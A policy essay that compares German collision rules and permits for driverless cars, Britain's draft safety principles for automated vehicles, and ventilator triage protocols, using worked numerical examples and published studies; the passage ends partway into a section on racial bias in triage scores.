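The federal government's bill of March 2021, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), turned part of the commission's work into section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act. Parliament passed it almost unchanged. Every driverless vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that does the following:

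- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it considers their importance, and human life has the highest priority.
- If it must endanger one human life or another, it applies no further weighting based on personal characteristics.

The reasons attached to the bill cite Rule 7 for the priority of life. They also give the same examples of personal characteristics as Rule 9: age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. But the drafters left out Rule 9's ban on offsetting and its protection for people who have no part in creating the risk.

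The German federal government gave two reasons for keeping the clause general. First, any rule on such dilemmas has to respect the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. Second, no list of dilemmas could be complete, so the government considered an abstract rule a better framework for the people who set the software's parameters.

In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022), Kriebitz, Max and Lütge find it plausible that the act follows the Constitutional Court in rejecting offsetting, but they want this stated clearly. (Lütge had been a member of the commission.) A court could use the constitution to interpret the clause as banning offsetting, but a manufacturer who reads only the clause will find nothing against comparing the number of people in a car's possible paths, because that number is not a personal characteristic of any of them.

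A government decree of June 2022 also bars driverless cars from ranking the lives of other road users or bystanders below those of their own occupants. Manufacturers have an obvious commercial reason to favor occupants. In 2016 a Mercedes manager said that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first, but the company soon backed away from the remark. The decree does not forbid manufacturers to rank occupants below everyone else, though few people would probably buy such a car.

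### Three people or one

Suppose a driverless car can no longer stop in time. If it stays in its lane, each of three people ahead has a 40 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, those three are safe, but one other person has a 70 per cent chance of dying. The passengers are in no danger either way. The expected number of deaths is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 if the car stays in its lane and 0.7 if it swerves.

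A manufacturer could program any of the rules below without using a single personal characteristic.

| Rule | Stay in lane | Swerve | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected victims | 1.2 | 0.7 | Swerves |
| Lowest risk for the person worst off | 40% | 70% | Stays |
| Lowest chance that anybody dies, if the three risks are independent | 78% | 70% | Swerves |
| Lowest chance that anybody dies, if the car kills all three or none | 40% | 70% | Stays |
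| Never steer towards a person who was not in danger | Allowed | Forbidden | Stays |

The duty to reduce harm favours swerving if "harm" means the expected number of victims, but the clause does not define it that way, and the dignity argument favours staying in lane. The law would require the car to swerve if it could hit an empty parked van without endangering anyone, because life ranks above property. Under the first rule, the car stays in lane only if the lone person counts for more than 1.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.7 times, as much as each of the others. A manufacturer would break the law by adding that weight because the person is a child, but probably not by adding it because the person is standing on the pavement.

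The same figures show the limits of the vaccination argument. Somebody with an equal chance of being any of the four people faces a risk of ¾ × 40 = 30 per cent if the car stays in lane and ¼ × 70 = 17.5 per cent if it swerves. Before the event, that person would choose a car that swerves. But somebody who always walks alone is never one of the three, so the rule only raises their risk. In practice, the program would therefore often fail to meet the commission's condition that it should lower everyone's risk equally.

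If the three people are the car's own passengers and the fourth is a pedestrian, a program that counts everyone equally still swerves into the pedestrian, even though the decree forbids the car to favour its passengers. Rule 9 would have protected the pedestrian because the pedestrian played no part in creating the risk. By leaving that sentence out, parliament gave bystanders less protection than the commission had recommended.

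The meaning of "personal characteristics" is also uncertain. Kriebitz and colleagues ask whether obeying traffic rules is one of them. If it is, a car would have to treat a jaywalker and a law-abiding pedestrian alike. The question is familiar from the Moral Machine, an online survey about crash dilemmas. The clause forbids weighting by age, but age can still affect the estimate of harm. At the same speed, a collision is more likely to kill a frail old man than a healthy young one. Software that estimates the danger accurately will therefore tend to steer away from the old man, and ignoring frailty would probably lead to more deaths. It is unclear whether using an age-dependent estimate of severity counts as weighting by age.

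### What the motor transport authority checks

The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, decides whether a type of vehicle may operate without a driver. The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks and document how it did so, prove that the electronics are secure against attack, and demonstrate a reliable radio link to a human supervisor. It must also make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets all the technical requirements of section 1e(2), including the collision clause. The KBA grants the permit if the requirements are met and the manufacturer has made this declaration.

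The German government conceded in 2021 that authorities could not yet check everything, because United Nations bodies were still working on the technical rules for automated vehicles. To avoid slowing the technology down, it decided to accept the manufacturer's declaration, for a transitional period, on any requirement that could not yet be tested, which left the check to the applicant. The collision clause is probably one of these requirements, since neither the clause nor the reasons given for the permit describe a scenario, threshold or other test that a car could fail.

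Testing compliance with the clause would be difficult. An examiner can use a dummy on a test track to check whether a car brakes for a child. But to find out whether the car gives forbidden weight to age, the examiner would have to stage many dilemmas that differ only in the people's ages, or inspect the software that compares possible paths. Section 1e requires neither. The government expected the KBA's new duties under the law to cost about €900,000 a year in staff, which would not pay for many such investigations.

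The KBA's powers are stronger once a vehicle is on the road. The owner must store data about accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and the KBA can demand them. If the KBA withdraws a permit, the vehicle must stop operating even while the manufacturer appeals. The list of data to be stored includes position, speed, acceleration and the software version, but not the risks that the software estimated for each possible path. An investigator could therefore establish that the car swerved away from three people and into one, but not learn whether the software had taken the number of people into account.

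A separate authority in each federal state approves the area where the vehicle may drive, and this approval may prevent more deaths than the collision clause does. In the bill's example, a state might exclude roads with unguarded level crossings. A robotaxi company must also register its vehicles and obtain a passenger transport licence (Kizilirmak 2026, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*).

### Which vehicles have permits

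Almost five years after the law came into force, nobody had successfully used its main procedure, the Level 4 operating permit. On 27 April 2026 the KBA told parliament's research service that no vehicle in Germany held one (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). The KBA had approved about 250 vehicles under testing permits, which the law treats separately. Some were Level 4 and others Level 3, where a human driver must be ready to take over.

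In September 2026 the Swedish company Einride announced that a truck without a driver's cab had begun carrying goods from a Lidl warehouse in Hesse under a "first-of-its-kind permit" from the KBA. The phrase could describe either an operating permit or an unusual testing permit. The truck drives about 400 metres, at night, at no more than 25 kilometres an hour, with a second vehicle accompanying it (Kellerhoff 2026, *Lidls fahrerloser Lkw*). At that speed it can nearly always stop, so it will hardly ever have to choose between people.

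Other projects were still at the testing stage. idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026) reports that a driverless shuttle received a permit for a public road in November through the KBA's testing route. The American company Waymo had announced test drives in Munich and hoped to open a commercial service towards the end of 2027. Volkswagen planned to start series production of its self-driving ID. Buzz in Hanover in 2027, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026).

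Meanwhile, more than 8,000 robotaxis were carrying paying passengers in over twenty cities, mainly in the United States and China. Kizilirmak finds Germany's slower pace understandable because its law puts testing and proof of safety before rapid growth. The slower pace also means there is no record yet by which to judge the KBA's reliability on the collision rule.

### Is the rule too vague to program?

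Critics object that the clause leaves engineers without an answer in the cases it was written for. Kriebitz and colleagues note that the clause is less detailed than the commission's own rules, and argue that the public sector, not companies, should decide whether the number of people saved matters. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to take reasonable measures to protect life, also supports the critics' case. Some lawyers conclude that a state which could require cars to save more people needs a good reason not to.

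Many engineers reply that the three-against-one case hardly ever happens. A car can seldom predict with certainty that it will hit somebody. Instead, it constantly compares small risks, such as when setting how much room to leave a cyclist. An expert group that advised the European Commission took this approach in its 2020 report on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. The group thought that it might be impossible to regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash, but that this behaviour could still be ethical if it resulted from how the car distributed risk in ordinary driving, and if that distribution made roads safer and treated different categories of road user more equally. A car might have to drive more carefully around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as people in cars.

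This describes driving better, but the moral question remains. Suppose a car passing a cyclist can move slightly further left, towards the oncoming traffic. In this invented example, moving left lowers the cyclist's risk of death from four in a million to two in a million, and raises an oncoming driver's from one in a million to two in a million. Over 100 million such manoeuvres, 200 fewer cyclists and 100 more drivers die. Any manufacturer has to make choices of this kind, and a strict ban on offsetting would make them impossible. Parliament may have been wise to leave the ban out for this reason. If so, it could have stated that software may add up small risks, and dealt separately with the rare case in which a car steers towards a particular person.

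The other reply is that human dignity forbids a fuller rule. This argument is strongest against a statute that would order the car to hit the lone pedestrian, since parliament would then be choosing to sacrifice an innocent person, much as it did in the law on hijacked aircraft. But the court was considering passengers whom the air force could identify, while programmers write a car's software before anyone knows who will be on the road. Dignity also does not rule out all legislation about whom to save, because in 2021 the same court required parliament to protect disabled people in intensive-care triage.

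Dignity is also a weak defence of the present arrangement, because the car will contain some rule whether or not parliament writes one. If counting lives is too serious a matter for an elected legislature, it is strange to let a carmaker do it without review. The KBA could at least require manufacturers to disclose which rule they use, without parliament having to resolve the dispute over offsetting.

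### What the industry wants changed

In May 2026, the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) collected the industry's requests for simpler approval, mostly from papers that companies and associations had written in 2024 and 2025. The main complaint was that approval is fragmented. German operating permits are valid only in Germany, and the European Union's own approval procedure, introduced in 2022, covers only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, and the car supplier Continental wanted the EU to approve large series as well. Continental also asked for testing permits valid across Europe and for lighter duties to monitor vehicles. MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-service company, complained more generally that Europe regulates more heavily than the United States and China.

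These requests do not amount to regulatory capture, since companies have an interest in selling the same car in several countries, and common rules could be as strict as the German ones. None of the requests in the collection concerns the collision clause. Engineers may regard dilemmas as too rare to matter, but manufacturers also have little reason to object to a clause they can satisfy largely by their own declaration.

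One request affects the clause indirectly. The association of German public transport operators wants companies to be able to install updates that improve passengers' comfort without a new assessment of the whole system, as long as the updates leave safety-related parts alone. This is reasonable for a new display or better heating control, but driving software can weigh comfort and safety in the same calculation. An update that smooths the ride by discouraging hard braking may also make the car brake later for a pedestrian.

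## Britain's safety principles for self-driving vehicles

Britain's parliament set two aims for the safety of self-driving vehicles and told the transport minister to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle meets them. The minister published ten draft principles in June 2026. The sixth limits how much a vehicle may add to the risks of any one group of road users, and is the closest Britain has to a rule on how cars allocate harm. Parliament itself has not written a collision rule, unlike Germany's parliament, which wrote one and left manufacturers to set the weights.

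### From Parliament to the road

The two aims in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* are that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that they should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Act then divides the work as follows:

1. The minister drafts a Statement of Safety Principles, after consulting organisations that represent vehicle businesses, road users and road safety.
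2. Both Houses of Parliament vote on it. Until they approve a statement, the minister cannot authorise any vehicle.
3. The minister authorises a vehicle, or a type of vehicle, for particular places and conditions if it can drive itself safely and legally there. In judging safety, the minister must have "particular regard" to the statement.
4. A named company answers for the vehicle's driving for as long as the authorisation lasts.
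5. The minister monitors the vehicles in use, publishes conclusions every year, and can fine companies, order them to put things right, or suspend an authorisation.
6. Independent inspectors investigate incidents without assigning blame. They publish recommendations, which bind nobody.

Parliament has the most control over the first statement of principles. A revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so a later minister could reword the sixth principle without a vote. The minister must have "particular regard" to each principle, but may still authorise a vehicle that does badly on one of them. By contrast, a single traffic offence by a vehicle gives the minister grounds to withdraw its authorisation.

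None of these arrangements is in operation yet. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which provides for the statement, had not come into force in August 2026. The public could comment on the draft from 17 June to 9 September, according to the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), and the government had published no response by early December. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the final version would come before it in 2027. In one published reply, *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology trade body ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

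### The careful and competent driver

The draft sets the safety standard at the lowest level the Act allows, equivalent to that of a careful and competent human driver. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) argues that this is still well above average, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Courts already use the phrase "careful and competent" when they decide whether someone drove carelessly. But a court judges a single instance of driving after it has happened, and nobody keeps statistics on how many people careful and competent drivers kill per mile. The department has therefore defined the standard by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather. Britain's driving-test agency has helped to turn the framework its examiners use to assess drivers into a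 set of competencies for vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which the benchmark is a human driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

An advantage of this approach is that officials can test a vehicle's behaviour before approving it. However, the approach assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will also be as safe as careful drivers. A car could signal, brake and keep its distance perfectly throughout a test and still have a rare fault that the examiner doesn't trigger.

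Many people want a higher standard. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) summarised a consultation on the previous government's proposal of "competent and careful", which 56 per cent of respondents supported and 39 per cent opposed. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could reach even this one. A call for evidence in 2025 drew 80 responses, which the department summarised in a companion paper to the consultation. Critics wrote that the standard implied acceptance of the current number of road deaths, and that machines which see in all directions and never get distracted should do better. One suggestion was to require them to be ten times safer than human drivers. The 65 organisations that replied included seven vehicle or technology developers and eleven safety and road user groups, but no disability group.

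The department replied that nobody had defined a standard above careful and competent, that such a standard might impose demands on developers beyond the international rules, and that delay would postpone the safety benefits. Delay is a serious concern if the vehicles really are safer. The lack of a definition is a weak objection, because the department also concedes that the call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving.

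Survey evidence supports the critics. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, only 36.8 per cent of respondents were willing to use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver, compared with 56.5 per cent for a slightly safer vehicle and about three in four for a much safer one. Willingness to ride in a vehicle is not the same as consent to share the road with it, but the results suggest that meeting the legal minimum may not be enough to win public support.

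### The six workshops

The department also paid for six deliberative workshops, in which 84 people heard from experts before discussing the standard. The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility ran separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), the share who thought the standard reasonable rose from 38 per cent beforehand to 73 per cent afterwards.

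The rise is weaker evidence than it appears, because the organisers showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. Without the graph, they disagreed widely. One participant thought that half of all drivers already qualified, while others wanted vehicles to match or beat the top 5 per cent. The workshops therefore show support for a demanding standard more clearly than support for the Act's wording.

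Participants were more consistent about who should check. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety results. Participants said they distrusted information from manufacturers. One driver in Leicester expected companies to put all their effort into a good launch and then let standards slip.

None of the research questions covered how vehicles should divide risk between people. The Leicester drivers listed managing moral decisions among the things a self-driving vehicle must be able to do, but the organisers had not set out to learn which decisions the drivers would accept.

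### Six hundred million miles

Some respondents wanted the statement to include a number, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but the department refused. It expects British fleets to be too small for some years to give statistically meaningful results. It also found it hard to choose a benchmark, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Injury figures also become available only after the vehicles are in use, too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

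For deaths, simple arithmetic supports the department. Britain has roughly five road deaths for every billion miles that vehicles travel. If a fleet has a death rate of λ per mile, and fatal crashes happen independently, the chance that it covers *m* miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λm)

To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, an examiner needs it to drive so far without a death that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−λm) equal to 0.05 gives λm ≈ 3. At the human rate of five deaths per billion miles, *m* is about 600 million miles. A thousand taxis that each drove 40,000 miles a year would take 15 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 950 million miles.

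A fleet with half the human death rate would usually fail this test, because it would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 600 million miles without a death. A fleet whose true death rate was 20 per cent below the human one would need to drive nearly 30 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving any improvement.

Five deaths per billion miles is also too lenient a benchmark for the Act, because it includes deaths caused by drunk and distracted drivers. If careful and competent drivers had half the average death rate (an invented figure), the 600 million miles would double to 1.2 billion.

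The department is right that no company could meet a target for deaths before authorisation. The argument against a target is weaker for injuries, which are far more common, and for the years after authorisation. The minister could authorise a fleet based on its behaviour and announce in advance the injury rate at which the authorisation would lapse.

### What would breach Principle 6?

Under draft Principle 6, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all". This includes minimising risk to occupants and other road users, and "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". When a danger arises, the vehicle should try to minimise the potential for harm. In the call for evidence, 85 per cent of those who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness.

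The draft does not define "disproportionate". In the invented figures below, human drivers and two self-driving fleets each cover the same distance.

| People seriously injured | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 60 | 40 | 57 |
| Cyclists | 40 | 44 | 38 |
| Total | 200 | 124 | 115 |

Fleet A injures 10 per cent more cyclists than human drivers do. This is a breach if "disproportionate" means out of line with the effect on the other two groups, because they are much safer than before. It probably isn't a breach if the word means out of proportion to the overall benefit, because four more cyclists are injured but 80 fewer people in the other groups are.

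Fleet B complies on either reading because no group's risk goes up. But injuries fall by 80 per cent for people inside vehicles and by only 5 per cent for pedestrians and cyclists. A manufacturer could program its cars to protect their passengers first and produce a result like this without breaking the limit on increases in risk.

Whether a shift in risk seems disproportionate also depends on how the risk is measured. When the car in the earlier example moves over to give a cyclist more room, the oncoming driver's risk doubles, but the driver and the cyclist then face the same risk, and fewer people die.

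Proving a breach would take a long time. If human drivers would injure 40 cyclists over the same distance, a count of 44 for the self-driving fleet could easily be due to chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rise of 10 per cent, at the same level of confidence as before, the regulator would have to wait until the fleet had driven far enough that human drivers would have injured about 640 cyclists.

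Respondents worried that sensors might fail to recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs or small children, and some pointed to facial recognition systems that perform badly on non-white faces. Police records will probably never include enough injuries to people in smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, to show whether a particular fleet fails to recognise them. Examiners could check this before approval by putting wheelchairs and child-sized dummies in front of the vehicle.

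Even if a breach were proven, the minister could take a car off the road only after concluding that it no longer drove to an acceptably safe standard or had broken a separate requirement of its authorisation. One advantage of Principle 6 over Germany's collision clause, which concerns the software's choice in a single crash, is that officials can compare injuries across groups without seeing any code.

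### Why explainability was left out

A regulator cannot determine from injury figures why cyclists are getting hurt. The software may leave them too little room because its designers gave weight to a smooth ride, which is a design choice, or the sensors may detect them late, which is a technical fault. To find out which it is, the regulator needs an explanation of what the system did.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* proposed to drop explainability from an earlier list of possible principles, along with cyber security and the ability to drive without human monitoring. Officials called explainability a "core enabler" of regulating AI safety, but also a developing field of research. They expected it to help mainly with regulating vehicles already in use and with the inspectors' investigations, so they preferred to cover it in other rules.

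Of those who answered, 61 per cent agreed with leaving the three principles out and 26 per cent disagreed. Most of the objectors wanted cyber security or explainability restored. They argued that people will not trust a car whose behaviour nobody can explain, and that without explanations it would be harder to check whether safety decisions are fair.

The department's position makes sense for a document about how vehicles should behave on the road. But if explainability is addressed only in later rules on investigations, manufacturers may already have settled their designs. The minister can demand information from a company and prosecute it for refusing, but the company cannot provide an explanation if its system wasn't built to produce one.

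### The UN regulation and the safety case

On 24 June 2026, a week after the British consultation opened, the United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards adopted a regulation on automated driving systems. The department had expected it to come into force in early 2027. The regulation covers type approval, the check a model must pass before anyone can sell it. British authorisation is an additional requirement.

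The regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, a set of formal processes for finding and controlling risks that continues after the vehicle is on the road. The authorities audit these processes and assess whether the manufacturer's simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. The manufacturer also submits a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

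Part of a safety case might claim that a car travelling at 20 miles an hour will not hit a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead. The argument is that the car reacts within 0.3 seconds, covering 2.7 metres, and then needs 5.7 metres to brake, so it stops after 8.4 metres. Track tests and simulations provide evidence for the reaction time and braking distance. A human driver who took 1.6 seconds to react, which one respondent said British courts accept as reasonable, would need about 20 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian.

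This is a good way to examine a system that no one can test in every situation, because it opens each assumption to challenge. But the manufacturer still chooses most of the claims. The argument above holds only if the sensors detect the pedestrian at once, in rain and at dusk as well as on a dry track. It also doesn't settle what the car should do at 10 metres if a cyclist is close behind.

A safety case under the regulation must show that the system is free from "unreasonable risk". Engineers take the phrase from an existing standard, which defines such risk as "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation generally accept one another's approvals. An official in one country may therefore judge which risks are socially acceptable for people in another, who might have wanted more protection for cyclists or less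 for passengers.

Britain keeps its own authorisation stage, where the minister could apply Principle 6 more strictly than foreign regulators would. But the department wants the two stages to mirror each other as far as possible, and several respondents urged it to add nothing to the UN requirements. The department has already cited the UN text as a reason not to set a higher national standard. That text requires a level of safety "at least equivalent" to that of a competent and careful driver, so it allows a higher one. The obstacles to a higher standard are cost and delay, which Parliament could decide to accept.

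### Manufacturers' evidence and Waymo's record

Some respondents complained that the British scheme relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases, without the independent scrutiny that new medicines get. Aviation regulators have a similar problem when they let aircraft makers certify parts of their own designs.

Under the Act, the minister's officials can check companies' safety information by demanding documents, questioning employees and searching premises with a warrant. Giving false or misleading safety information can lead to five years in prison, or 14 if it concealed a heightened risk of a type of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone. These penalties should deter lying, but they are less useful against a company that sincerely believes its optimistic simulations.

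Outsiders will find it harder to check the vehicles' performance. The Act makes it an offence for officials to pass on information they collect from companies unless regulations or another law permit it, and it gives some protection to commercial interests. Under the Act, the minister must publish conclusions about the vehicles' performance every year but need not publish the data behind them.

Waymo's record shows how good a manufacturer's evidence can be. The consultation paper cites the company's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, with the same reduction for motorcyclists. Every group was safer on these figures, so Waymo would have no difficulty meeting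 Principle 6. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury. Waymo also supplied data for that study, but a company has less control over who files a claim than over its own crash reports.

The figures are weak evidence about deaths. At Britain's average rate, 56.7 million miles of driving would result in about 0.28 deaths, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a three-in-four chance of having none. Waymo has driven much further since, but the British consultation relied on the older figures.

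The comparison would also fall short of the draft's rules. Under Principle 10, comparisons with human drivers should use similar places, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo compared its cars with ordinary drivers in American cities. Using careful drivers instead would probably reduce the measured benefit less than one might expect. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as average ones, an 85 per cent reduction would shrink to 70 per cent, and the benefit would vanish only if careful drivers had 85 per cent fewer crashes than average. It is harder to work out from American data whether the cars would drive as well on British streets.

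The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) raises that doubt. The committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and who questioned the operators' safety claims. It was not convinced that American results would carry over to London's complex road network. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* finds that most Londoners feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars, though they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

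London may get driverless taxis before Parliament votes on the principles. O'Malley (2026) reports in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* that Waymo, Wayve and Baidu were testing there in October, and that Wayve had begun to carry passengers with a safety driver on board. The government can already license passenger services through a separate permit scheme, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Transport for London has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide, but has not given a publication date.

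## Triage rules for scarce intensive care

A hospital that runs short of ventilators may have only hours to decide which patients get them, so some governments have written crisis triage protocols in advance. Some of these protocols also determine who has to give a ventilator up. New York published one of the first American protocols but never made it binding. Germany's federal parliament passed a binding rule, but the country's Constitutional Court struck it down in 2025 because the parliament had no power to pass it.

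### New York's three steps

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law is an advisory body of doctors, lawyers, clergy, academics and the state's health commissioner. It worked with the state health department on a first draft, *Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (NYS Workgroup on Ventilator Allocation in Influenza Pandemic, 2007), and released it for public comment. It then held 13 focus groups around the state in 2011 and published a revised version, *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015).

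The aim is to save the most lives, and a life counts as saved if the patient survives the present illness, however long they live afterward. The task force considered treating patients in order of arrival, drawing lots, giving health workers priority and relying on doctors' unaided judgment, but rejected each as the main method. It also refused to count old age against anyone. A child can get priority over an adult with the same chance of survival, because the task force found that the public strongly prefers to save children.

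For adults the protocol has three steps:

1. The treating doctor checks for conditions that will kill the patient almost at once even with aggressive treatment, such as a cardiac arrest that does not respond to it. These patients get no ventilator during the shortage.
2. The doctor works out the patient's SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). It gives 0 to 4 points for the failure of each of six systems (lungs, heart and circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and brain), so the worst possible total is 24. The score determines a colour.
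3. The doctor repeats the assessment after 48 hours, after 120 hours and every 48 hours from then on. A patient who is not improving can lose the ventilator to somebody with a better claim.

| Colour | SOFA score at the first assessment | Access to a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below 7 | First |
| Yellow | 8 to 11 | If any remain after the red patients |
| Blue | 12 or more, or an excluding condition | Only if there is a surplus |
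| Green | Does not need a ventilator | None |

If several red patients have equal prospects, the hospital draws lots. It also draws lots to decide which blue patient loses a ventilator, and takes ventilators from yellow patients only if no blue ones are left. No red patient loses a ventilator, even if another red patient is waiting.

A triage officer or committee, rather than the treating doctor, assigns the colour from the clinical data, without any contact with the patient. This lets the doctor keep acting for the patient, but the person who decides has little more information than a computer would. Families can appeal before the decision takes effect, but only over a procedural or technical error, such as an officer's failure to consider one of the criteria.

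The thresholds assign no colour to a patient who scores exactly 7, as Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*. They had to choose a colour before they could run the rule on a computer, and they chose red. A triage officer would probably have handled such a case, but any hospital that automated the protocol would have left that choice to a programmer.

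### Guidance without legal force

The task force chose voluntary guidelines because nobody had tried the protocol in a real emergency, and it feared that binding regulations would have unforeseen effects and be too slow to change as medical knowledge improved. But a doctor who removed a ventilator under the guidelines had no guarantee that a court would accept them as a defence. The task force therefore asked for a law that would let the health commissioner set a special standard of care in an emergency and would protect those who followed it from civil and criminal liability.

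The guidelines were still voluntary when covid-19 reached New York in 2020. According to newspaper text archived by News Sniffer, the health department answered questions about triage by citing Governor Andrew Cuomo's position that triage should not be necessary. Cuomo had issued an order protecting doctors from lawsuits, but a representative of the American College of Physicians thought it did not go far enough. Hospitals and doctors saw no action from the state and began to work out common rules among themselves.

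The hospital group Catholic Health adapted the state guidelines in *Considerations for Allocating Medical Resources during Covid-19* (2020), which is marked "Not for Public Distribution". The task force had spent years collecting the public's views, and transparency was one of its five ethical principles. But the state never put its guidelines into force, so patients could have been subject to a version they were not allowed to read.

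*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found public guidance on allocating ventilators in only 26 states, with large differences between them. Maryland's guidance followed a series of public forums.

### Two protocols and the same patients

Wunsch and colleagues applied two well-known protocols, New York's and one by the doctors Douglas White and Bernard Lo, to the records of 40,439 intensive-care admissions of patients who had been on a ventilator, at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Both protocols use the SOFA score, but White and Lo's adds points for chronic illnesses that shorten life.

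New York's protocol put 3,612 admissions in the lowest priority group, and White and Lo's put 1,738 there. Only 655 admissions were in both groups, about one in seven of those that at least one protocol ranked last. Agreement between the protocols was 0.20 on the usual statistical scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. New York's protocol ranked 1,434 admissions last that White and Lo's ranked first.

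Some of this disagreement is moral, because White and Lo meant to count years of life and New York did not. But neither protocol was good at identifying patients a ventilator could not help. All of these patients had actually received one, and 39 per cent of those in New York's lowest-priority group left hospital alive, as did 56 per cent of those in White and Lo's.

The score also depends on when the measurements are taken. Wunsch and colleagues calculated it twice, from the first measurements in a patient's first 24 hours and from the worst. The two totals differed for 60 per cent of admissions, and by two points or more for nearly a fifth.

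### New York's rule in New York's surge

A later study, *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline During the Spring 2020* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), tested the whole protocol, including the removal of ventilators, on patient records from the crisis itself. The records came from one hospital system that had owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic, and the researchers assumed that rationing would begin once 250 patients needed one. Under this assumption, the crisis lasted about 15 days and involved 674 patients, all of whom had in fact received a ventilator. The researchers therefore knew who had survived on a ventilator, and they assumed that anyone who lost or was refused one would have died. Because the protocol uses lotteries, they ran the simulation 10,000 times.

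On average, the protocol left 164 patients without a ventilator, including about 154 who were already on one when it was withdrawn. Of the 164, 44.4 per cent had actually survived, compared with 34.8 per cent of the new patients who received the freed ventilators. That amounts to about 73 survivors in the first group and about 53 in the second. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), so chance could account for it, but there is no sign in these figures that the rule would have saved lives.

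The main fault was in the third step. A patient who had scored 6 for a week without improving became blue, while a new arrival with the same score was red. Nearly half of those who lost out had been on a ventilator for seven days or more and had either a low score that was not improving or a score between 8 and 11. About 61 per cent of these patients had survived. The task force had planned for influenza, and its timetable was probably too short for people who recovered slowly from covid-19.

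Missing data caused another problem. About half of the daily scores lacked at least one of the six parts, often because a test had not seemed necessary or because sedated patients could not respond. The researchers followed common practice and counted a missing part as 0, the score for healthy. Nearly a third of the patients rated red on arrival lacked three or more parts. Only a fifth of the red patients with this much missing data survived, about the same share as among blue patients. In software, a default like this can move a dying patient to the front of the queue without anyone having decided that it should.

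Walsh and colleagues then ranked the blue patients by their current score instead of drawing lots among them. Under this version, 24 more people lost out, but only 25.3 per cent of all those who lost out would have survived. The improvement is large, but the researchers tested the change on the same patients whose records had revealed the fault, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere. The task force could have tested the 2015 version on older records in much the same way.

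### Errors between Black and white patients

A triage score may be poor at distinguishing patients who will die from those who will live, or it may systematically overstate the risk of death for one group. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) tested for both problems in Black and white patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals.

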